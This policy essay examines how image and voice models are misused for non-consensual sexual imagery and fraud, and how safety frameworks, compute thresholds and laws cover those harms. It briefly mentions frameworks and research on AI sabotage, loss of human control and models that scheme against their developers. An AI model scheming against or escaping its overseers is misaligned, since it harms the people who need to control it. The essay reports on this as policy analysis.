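The US Justice Department had seized similar sites in June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. Seizing a domain stops people from reaching a site at its usual address, but it doesn't remove the models from anyone's computer.

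Private companies have sometimes had more effect than prosecutors. The site Mr. Deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after an essential service provider cut it off. That spring, Civitai banned all models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment processors.

### Whether demand would have found a way

People wanted fake sexual images long before Stable Diffusion, and some would have obtained them whatever its developer did. A Reddit forum for face-swapped pornography had about 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many of them moved to Mr. Deepfakes. After Civitai banned models of real people, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them, according to reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

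A July 2026 Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald describes a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers. More than half said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many already know how to reach the services through messaging apps or websites. This matters for policy because these teenagers don't need an app store or an advertisement to find the services. The share who said they were victims is far higher than the one in 17 direct victims that Thorn found in late 2024. Growth might explain some of the difference, but the samples and questions probably explain a good deal of it too.

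Developers' and distributors' decisions still seem to make some difference. Demand was much the same when DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion came out, yet only Stable Diffusion became a common tool for abuse. The operators of the network that WIRED exposed also paid for tens of thousands of advertisements, which they probably wouldn't have done if everyone who might use their apps was already searching for them. The 5,000 models that reappeared after Civitai's ban are only about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on the site, though this comparison is rough because people may have kept many more in private.

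Kamachee and colleagues answer the argument from demand by comparing fake nudes to digital piracy. Determined people can still find pirated films, but one review they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They expect inconvenience to work at least as well against fake nudes, because many offenders are minors with little technical skill. A boy who taps on an advertisement during a lesson might not spend an evening installing software. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because someone who gives up on pirating a film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful alternative and may search harder.

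None of these counts tracks individual users, so they can't show how many people gave up after a site closed and how many went elsewhere. Demand explains well why the abuse survives each closure, but not why more people take part when a tool becomes easier to find and use.

### Hosted abusers and open language models

The Grok episode shows most clearly that hosting a model does not by itself prevent abuse. xAI could refuse requests but rarely did so for two weeks. Ding and colleagues cite an April 2026 NBC News report that Apple had also put pressure on xAI by threatening to remove Grok from its app store over the images. They also cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis, so stricter hosts had failures too. Nudify services are also hosted, and their operators could block every request but make their money by accepting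 them.

Fraudsters can download an open voice-cloning model, but several commercial services will also clone a voice for anyone who ticks a box to confirm they have consent. Publishing the weights therefore makes less difference to voice fraud than to sexual images, at least until the hosted services check for consent properly.

Few cases of abuse have been documented for open language models such as Llama and Qwen, though some misuse must go unseen. One example is the Russian malware that used Qwen. The short record suggests that open weights alone are not enough to produce visible abuse.

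Criminals may also have less reason to download a language model than an image model. A scammer's message often looks like ordinary correspondence, so ChatGPT may translate it, as it did for the scam centres in Cambodia. A request to undress a woman in a photograph is much easier to recognise, and most large companies try to refuse it, so people who want such pictures have a strong reason to look for a model that no company controls. If this is right, the medium still matters, because it affects how easily a host can tell an abusive request from a lawful one. Open weights make the most difference where hosts can recognise abuse and do refuse it.

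### Safeguards for models that anyone can download

A developer that plans to publish a model has to build the safeguards into the model itself, because users can remove anything added around it. Filtering the training data is the best-tested method. Someone who wants sexual output from a filtered model first has to train the model to produce it, which takes effort and skill. But enough fine-tuning can succeed, and once one person has shared the result, others don't need to repeat the work. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues doubt that filtering can achieve much. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for its Wan model, but people still widely use Wan to make sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues couldn't judge how well Alibaba had filtered the data, because the company published no details and didn't answer their questions.

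Developers can also try to suppress an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. Further training can partly reverse the effects of most current methods. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless ones. This laboratory result is promising, but a determined user can keep training for longer.

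Testing should reflect what users can do to an open model. Trying out prompts on the original doesn't show how it behaves after someone has fine-tuned it for pornography. None of the ten video developers reported a test that included such fine-tuning, and none reported a staged release, in which a company first runs the model on its own servers and corrects the problems it sees. Some may have done more than they disclosed, especially in languages other than English. Only the developer of CogVideoX replied to the researchers. It said it had filtered its data and tested for sexual output, but gave no details.

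Some popular safeguards suit other problems better. A watermark can help investigators trace an image, but it doesn't undo the humiliation of the person depicted. Ding and Suresh note that many nudify tools already label their images as fake. They also argue that much official guidance assumes a large company's model that takes written prompts, whereas a nudify tool needs only a photograph.

Hosting sites can do more to protect adults, judging by what they do to protect children. Civitai had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic images of minors. Rules about adults are harder to enforce because they depend on consent, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring uploaders to provide evidence of consent. A year after Civitai banned models of real people, Kamachee and colleagues still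 found more than 29,000 models on the two sites whose names contained words often associated with sexual abuse. One of those words was "realistic", so many of the models may be harmless.

These measures also burden people who do nothing wrong. A staged release is harder for a university group than for Alibaba, and open weights let outside researchers study safety without a company's permission. Filtering also stops people from making sexual images of invented characters or consenting adults. Stability AI's experience with Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that a developer who filters strictly may lose many users to a model that it or someone else has already released.

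## What threat models and safety rules have covered

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, a year before any leading AI company published a formal policy on dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. In these policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, a company names the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. It commits to testing for them and adding safeguards when a model gets close to having them. The frameworks are the clearest public statement of which harms the companies plan for, although they leave out much of the companies' routine safety work.

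### The harms that trigger special safeguards

The three most prominent frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None lists sexual imagery or impersonation among the harms that trigger safeguards.

| Framework | Harms covered | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research in fields such as AI and weapons | Catastrophic, such as a threat to human existence or to global stability |
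| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of human control | Severe, with a lower "significant" level for some of the risks |

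A threshold in these documents describes something a model can do. Anthropic's first threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic science education make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep filters that screen conversations, limits on who can be exempted from those filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic's published change log lists several revisions between February and May 2026, including a new definition of the threshold for novel weapons. None of the changes it describes concerns sexual images or cloned voices. Such an omission matters less for Anthropic than for its competitors, because its models mainly produce text and code.

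OpenAI explains in the most detail how it chooses which harms to cover. It tracks a capability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm that is severe enough, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Fake nudes are immediate, and testers can easily measure whether a model makes them. But they fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severity, and so does recorded AI fraud. The $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 is less than a hundredth of even $100 billion. Whether these harms count as new is less clear. OpenAI counts a harm as new if people could not have caused it with the tools available in about 2021, and DeepNude was already undressing women in photographs in 2019. But scale, cost and who could cause the harm also count, and nobody in 2021 could have made 1.8 million sexualised edits in nine days, as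 Grok's users probably did. These harms are therefore excluded mainly because they are not severe enough.

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for the harms its framework covers. It wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. It also notes that some safeguards have to address harms that have never happened. A framework built this way would leave out fake nudes, however many cases investigators recorded, unless the total damage reached the threshold.

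In the 2025 version, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion because it decided that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It now deals with influence operations through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced the reports on banned accounts that contain much of the evidence about the misuse of text models.

Google DeepMind covers "harmful manipulation", but its threshold concerns a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it, such as a chatbot that talks someone into something. Deepfakes don't fit this description, because a person who watches a fake video of a politician never interacts with the model that made it. Google DeepMind also calls this threshold exploratory. The company has a lower "significant" level that might suit a harm like image abuse better, but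 so far it has set such levels only for weapons and for models that could escape human control. It says it may add others.

The counts below come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the threat models in all twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. It therefore uses older versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies.

| Threat named in the policy | Policies, out of 12 |
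|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research or self-improvement | 6 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 0 |
| Impersonation or fraud | 0 |

Cohere, which mainly sells text models to businesses, is the only company that names child sexual exploitation. For xAI, METR lists loss of control and malicious use, "including" weapons and cyberattacks, which leaves room for other harms. But xAI's policy did not stop people from using Grok to undress women in images on X, which began the same month METR compiled the list.

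These frameworks do affect how companies act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. No comparable rule would make OpenAI stop work on a model because it was good at editing photos of people to make them appear nude.

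### Where the companies deal with sexual images and voices

The companies do address these harms, mostly through usage policies, which are rules about what customers may do. These policies commonly ban child abuse material and deceptive impersonation. Anthropic writes in its framework that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and it leaves those to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Google DeepMind describes its framework as one part of Google's wider safety practices.

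A ban prevents misuse only to the extent that the company enforces it. xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when the Grok episode began.

Companies have also made public promises about sexual images. In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others agreed to child-safety principles drawn up by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to keep abuse material out of training data, test whether their models could produce it, and release models only after checking them for child safety. Stability AI and Civitai also signed, so these principles, unlike the frontier frameworks, reached makers and distributors of open image models. In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the White House about sexual images of adults. One was to remove nude images from training data where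 appropriate.

All of these promises are voluntary. They also came well after Stable Diffusion, whose weights nobody could recall.

OpenAI paid early attention to voice cloning. In March 2024 it described Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but held back a general release because of the risk of misuse. A few months later it released GPT-4o, which can speak. The system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits, describes how OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to a few approved voices and added a program that cuts off speech in any other voice. The card also rates the model on the categories then in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, but those ratings did not cover voice impersonation.

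The two kinds of policy work differently before a release. A framework sets a capability level in advance and specifies what the company must do when a model reaches it. For voices and sexual images, a company can decide case by case how good its filters have to be. A nudity filter may be stricter than anything in a framework, and many people who use image generators encounter it more often than a bioweapons filter. But outsiders have no published standard for judging whether it is strict enough.

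Government advice has a similar gap. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on reducing the risks of synthetic content. It recommends filtering training data, prompts and outputs, recording where content came from, and keeping digital fingerprints of known abusive images so that sites can block copies. Ding and Suresh credit the report with acknowledging open face-swap models and nudify tools, but say its methods rest on the mistaken assumption that the technology is trustworthy and only some of its users are malicious. The developer of a nudify tool has no reason to add a filter that blocks the images the tool is built to make. Fingerprints are also easier to collect for images of children, because police already hold databases of known abuse material. For adults, the service StopNCII.org relies on people to submit fingerprints of their own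 intimate images.

### Compute thresholds

Several laws identify the models that need the most scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them. Lawmakers can't measure danger directly, but developers can estimate training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. More computation has usually meant a more capable model, at least among models of the same type and period.

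The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's and is due to take effect in January 2027.

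Stable Diffusion's training took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips, according to its developer's founder. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieved 30 percent of that maximum:

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/200 of the European threshold and 1/2,000 of the American ones. The 30 percent is a guess, but even if the chips had run at full speed the whole time, which never happens, the total would still be about 1/60 of the European threshold of 10²⁵.

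The same method gives rough figures for other models whose chip-hours are public. Some of these models used the newer H100 chip, which performs up to about 989 trillion such operations a second.

| Model | Chip-hours | FLOP at 30% | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS (voice) | 1,344 (A100), a minimum | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 22,000 times below | 220,000 times below |
| The $1,890 image model | 504 (H100) | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 19,000 times below | 190,000 times below |
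| Stable Diffusion | 150,000 (A100) | 5.1 × 10²² | 200 times below | 2,000 times below |
| Grok 4 | 246 million (H100) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 26 times above | 2.6 times above |

No plausible change to these thresholds would have brought in the voice model without also bringing in thousands of harmless research projects.

The newest tools for making fake sexual video may be much closer to the legal limits than earlier picture and voice models. The final training run of the Chinese video model Hailuo 02 cost perhaps $18 million. If its developer paid $2 an hour for H100-class chips and ran them at 30 percent utilization, the run took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold. The cost estimate is very uncertain, so the true figure could easily be above or below the threshold.

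The European rules also have a lower tier, which requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy on copyright. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video from text. Stable Diffusion's training took about half that amount, so it would not qualify. Even if it had qualified, these duties would not have required its developer to prevent sexual images.

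Adapted models fall even further below any limit. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A full day of fine-tuning on one A100 uses about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of that threshold for Stable Diffusion. The makers of the celebrity models on Civitai often needed much less than a day.

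A lower threshold wouldn't automatically have covered image abuse, because the laws also define which harms count. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, the harms include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fake nudes might not count toward either figure, however many were made. The $25 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong would have to be 40 times larger to qualify, and all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 report would fall short even if they were counted as one incident.

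OpenAI's document covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks that companies must assess under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code also mentions child abuse material and NCII as matters companies should consider when looking for further systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to treat either as one. Manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so the rules might cover a deepfake of a candidate, though they would not cover one of a schoolgirl. Even for manipulation, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

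AI companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The laws therefore adopted the companies' earlier focus on rare and very large harms.

Size was not the only obstacle. By the estimate above, xAI's Grok 4 exceeded both thresholds, but a law about catastrophes gave California little basis for acting on bikini edits. The European Commission opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which regulates very large online platforms. X falls under that law because of how many people use it, regardless of its models' cost or computation.

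### Rules that apply to small models

Some duties in the AI Act don't depend on computing power. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is artificial. The original law set both duties to start in August 2026. They also apply to open-source systems, which the Act exempts from many of its other requirements.

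Article 50 of the EU AI Act would cover the makers of Stable Diffusion and F5-TTS. It would do less about people who misuse these models, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate has no duty under Article 50 to label it, and a label would not help the classmate much. A mark in an audio file is also of little use to a grandmother who gets a scam call in a cloned voice.

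California's AI Transparency Act sets its threshold by audience size instead, covering generative systems with more than one million monthly users. It requires their providers to put a hidden marker in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. Text is exempt. The state postponed the start from January to August 2026. The act is one of the few rules aimed specifically at synthetic media, but nobody counts the monthly users of a voice model that people download and run at home.

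### Evaluations and money

Research on safety testing has also favoured text. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Laura Weidinger reviewed safety tests for generative AI and found few for images, audio or video. In a 2024 follow-up, Maribeth Rauh and colleagues examined more than 200 evaluations and called this shortage the "modality gap". They also found that several social harms had no tests, and that most tests looked at a model on its own, without the people and products around it.

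These reviews are now old, and developers have since added image and voice features to most of their main products. Kamachee and colleagues' 2025 survey of open video models suggests that part of the gap remained, because none of the ten developers it covered reported testing a model after fine-tuning it for sexual content.

The number of published tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. Testing a language model takes more work because the model can do more things, from writing malware to giving medical advice. A company can check an image model for nudity with one good classifier and a large set of prompts. A fair division of effort would therefore not require an equal number of tests for each medium.

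Spending figures would be more informative, but the companies' frameworks don't show how many people or how much computing power they assign to each type of harm. One of the few public promises came in 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems smarter than humans. That research addresses a harm with no victims yet. Fortune reported the following year that the research team never received that much computing power. Comparing the promise with spending on image abuse would require a figure for that spending. Much of the work on image abuse happens outside AI companies, at hotlines, charities and police forces that also handle real photographs, so an "AI safety" budget would not include most of it.

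The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, covers misuse more evenly than the companies' frameworks do. Its first topic under malicious use is AI-generated content and criminal activity, including scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Influence, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons follow. The order shows that the scientific advice available to governments treated synthetic media as a central kind of misuse, though it doesn't rank the harms by importance.

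### Laws on fake sexual images

The main US federal law on this subject, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish real or computer-generated intimate images of people without their consent. President Trump signed it in May 2025. In September 2026, a court gave the first sentence under the Act, 15 years in prison, to a man whose crimes also included threats of violence (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

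Since 19 May 2026, a second part of the law has required online platforms to give victims a way to request removal of an image, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, which enforces this part, opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted warning letters to at least 15 companies before the deadline. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) describes further letters in which the FTC threatened nudify services with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

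In its letters to nudify sites, the FTC objected that they had no process for people to request the removal of images appearing on them, but it did not tell them to stop making fake nudes. It added that it had not formally found any violation. According to IAPP, the removal duty applies only to services that "primarily" provide a forum for material from users, so a nudify service that sends each picture privately to its customer and displays nothing could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it.

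The duty also relies on the victim to find the image and report it first, and then to report the platform if it does nothing. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to the public in September how to make that second report. A victim whose classmates share a picture in a private chat may be unable to make either report.

Ding and colleagues examined how far US laws cover the technology that makes the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only to the platforms that distribute them. Of 63 state laws in 44 states, most punish individuals who create, request or share such images, and only five explicitly address technology companies. Two of those five (in California and New York) apply to the sites where the images appear, as the federal act does.

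The states that address the tools use different tests. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a sexual deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law depends on what the tool was designed to do. An app built for abuse that nobody has used yet could therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. The reverse might be true of a general image model with a weak filter.

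In May 2026 Minnesota went further and passed a ban on nudification itself. Whoever owns or controls a website, app or other service may not nudify pictures for users or let users do it themselves. Ding and colleagues read the ban as covering services but not the underlying models. On that reading, Minnesota could pursue an app built on Stable Diffusion but not the developer who published the model's weights.

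xAI sued in July to have the law blocked as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology policy and has little sympathy for Grok, thinks the company has a good case because the law is far too broad. Minnesota's difficulty is a general one. A ban has to describe the forbidden function in words that don't also catch ordinary photo editors, and in the United States it has to respect free speech as well.

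Britain has made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it. The offence comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026, after the Grok episode increased pressure on ministers. The government also decided to ban nudification tools through its Crime and Policing Bill, which included a separate offence for AI tools made to produce child abuse images. That separate offence is unusual because it covers models as well as services, so someone could commit it by possessing a model fine-tuned to produce such images, however little computing was used to train it.

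In the European Union, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act. The deal reportedly expanded the Act's list of banned practices to include AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban would apply to models of any size. The Act would address this abuse directly for the first time, since the version that EU lawmakers passed in 2024 dealt with deepfakes mainly through labelling.

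### Laws on cloned voices

US law on cloned voices is older and patchier. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to play one. The ruling gave regulators and state prosecutors a simple way to act against mass robocalls. It is less clear whether it covers a fraudster who speaks live through voice-changing software, and it may not deter people who are already committing fraud.

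Since April 2024, an FTC rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies has let the agency seek refunds and fines. The rule covers a scammer who poses as a bank or tax office, but not one who poses as the victim's grandson. In February 2024, the agency had proposed extending it to impersonation of individuals and holding companies responsible for supplying tools they had reason to know people would use for such impersonation. When the agency asked for public comment on another change in September 2026, the rule was still called "Impersonation of Government and Businesses", according to Newsroom America. The new proposal concerns how platforms optimise advertising, so it might help against fake celebrity investment videos but would not address telephone calls.

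Tennessee again goes further in regulating the tools themselves. Its ELVIS Act of 2024, which the music industry supported, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. It allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A general voice-cloning model probably isn't covered, because it can copy any voice and has many lawful uses, such as narrating audiobooks. The Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify's missing consent checks relies instead on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

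## Was safety effort misdirected?

The suspicion that safety effort went to the wrong models amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Documented misuse of AI has fallen heavily on image and voice models.
2. People could have foreseen that it would.
3. AI safety researchers and companies concentrated on frontier language models.
4. Effort should follow documented harm.

If all four are true, the researchers and companies put much of their effort in the wrong place.

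The premise about documented misuse is the easiest to support. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. That comparison excludes the Grok images. But the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, so the data show that fakes are common, but not that cheap models made them.

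Some critics also overstate how much generative AI is misused. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) claims that such imagery likely accounts for more than half of all use of generative AI. The figures it cites cover Grok's images and deepfake videos, not the use of chatbots to write emails or code.

### Who saw it coming

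Warnings appeared years before Stable Diffusion. The reporter Samantha Cole was writing about face-swapped pornography before the word "deepfake" existed. She argues in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* that sexual abuse has always been the technology's primary use. In February 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that attackers could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. Some of them worked at institutes that study catastrophic risks, so the research community now accused of overlooking voice fraud had helped predict it.

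In July 2018, *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron, warned that the technology would spread quickly to both sophisticated and unsophisticated users. By the end of 2019 the harm was real. DeepNude had come out, and a British energy company had reported losing money to a cloned voice.

OpenAI's precautions with DALL-E 2 in April 2022 may be the best evidence that a developer could foresee the abuse, because the company would hardly have taken them unless it expected people to try. It seems to have thought less about what other developers would do. In a late 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people worried about catastrophic AI risk, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew criticised OpenAI's detailed report on the model's risks for barely mentioning imitations, even though others had already imitated its language model GPT-3. They called the failure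 to prevent misuse foreseeable, but they were writing after Stable Diffusion's release.

The correct warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. Chesney and Citron's subtitle lists privacy, democracy and national security, and much of the later worry was about democracy. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) finds no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024. Someone who had taken every warning equally seriously in 2018 would have prepared for several disasters that did not happen.

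Sexual abuse was already a known harm, though. Casper and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic, so the type of harm and its likely victims were foreseeable well before August 2022. It was much harder to predict that a little-known company would give away a model nearly as good as DALL-E 2 within five months.

### What safety researchers worked on

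In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook papers on AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 11 percent of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is.

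The same data are also strong evidence against the idea that safety researchers were preoccupied with catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that scheme against their developers, or ways to control such models. By this count, researchers at these conferences neglected catastrophic misuse as well. Nearly three quarters of the papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Much of that work could help against many kinds of misuse.

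The results depend heavily on definitions. Silva assigned each paper to a single class and deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, so a paper on social bias in language models normally counted as ethics. *Brainrot* (2026), which counts more broadly, reports more than 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences and journals in 2025. The two largest topics are information hazards (risks from what a model reveals) and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious actors and harmful content rank third and fourth, far behind.

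By Silva's yearly figures, only 160 of the nearly 24,000 papers these conferences published from 2020 to 2022 were about safety. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, there was therefore very little frontier safety research at these conferences to redirect. The charge of misdirection is more plausible for the years since 2023, when the field was growing fast and the abuse was well known.

Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. This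 supports the complaint that companies publish little about harm in the real world. But Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", so their sample can't show how much work went into image and voice models.

### Present harms against catastrophes

Some critics think the fear of catastrophe does damage. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use such talk to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already cause.

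Others put the largest risks first. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence might replace humans as the dominant species. He called this "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark's point is true if extinction happens, but it leaves open how likely extinction is and whether more spending would prevent it.

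Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step and find that its causal claims lack evidence. For example, investment in AI rose as talk of extinction spread, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in this debate, but the point about causation doesn't depend on his affiliation.

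People who make the distraction argument want different things. Gebru wants companies to answer for present harms. Some of the speakers whose reasoning is analyzed in *Why They Disagree* (2025) worry about crowding out but also complain that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions on AI. They could agree with Gebru that attention is misplaced and still oppose any new rule on image generators.

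Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how different headlines about AI affect public opinion. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. This is good evidence against the simple claim that warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms. It doesn't settle how research funders and company managers behave, because they have to divide limited resources between the two kinds of risk even if they worry about both.

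The philosopher Huw Price rejects the choice between the two kinds of risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he asks why we shouldn't care about both and the connections between them, though he grants that there are questions about how to divide resources. Casper and colleagues thought sexual deepfakes were both a serious harm in their own right and a warning of what could happen when developers copy and release more dangerous systems.

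Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy argue similarly in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) that awareness of one danger draws attention to similar ones. They add that short-term problems may matter less over time. That may not comfort a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her today, and it again depends on the larger danger being real enough to plan for.

### An example with invented numbers

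Comparing the two kinds of harm means multiplying the size of each by its probability. Suppose fake nudes hurt 100,000 people a year in some country, and each victim's harm counts as one point. That makes 100,000 points a year, with near certainty. Now suppose an attacker with AI's help might cause a disaster that kills a million people, and each death counts as 1,000 points. The disaster would total a billion points. These numbers and those in the table below are invented.

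If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected harm is 100,000 points a year, the same as for fake nudes. At 1 in 1,000 the expected harm is ten times higher, and at 1 in 100,000 it is ten times lower. Allocating safety effort by expected harm therefore requires estimating a probability that nobody can measure.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show where to spend the next dollar, because that depends on how much harm the dollar would prevent. Suppose an extra $1 million would reduce fake nudes by 2 percent, preventing 2,000 points of harm a year. The last two columns show how many points the same money would prevent if it reduced the chance of the disaster by 0.1 or 1 percent of its current value.

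| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Prevented by a 0.1% reduction | Prevented by a 1% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
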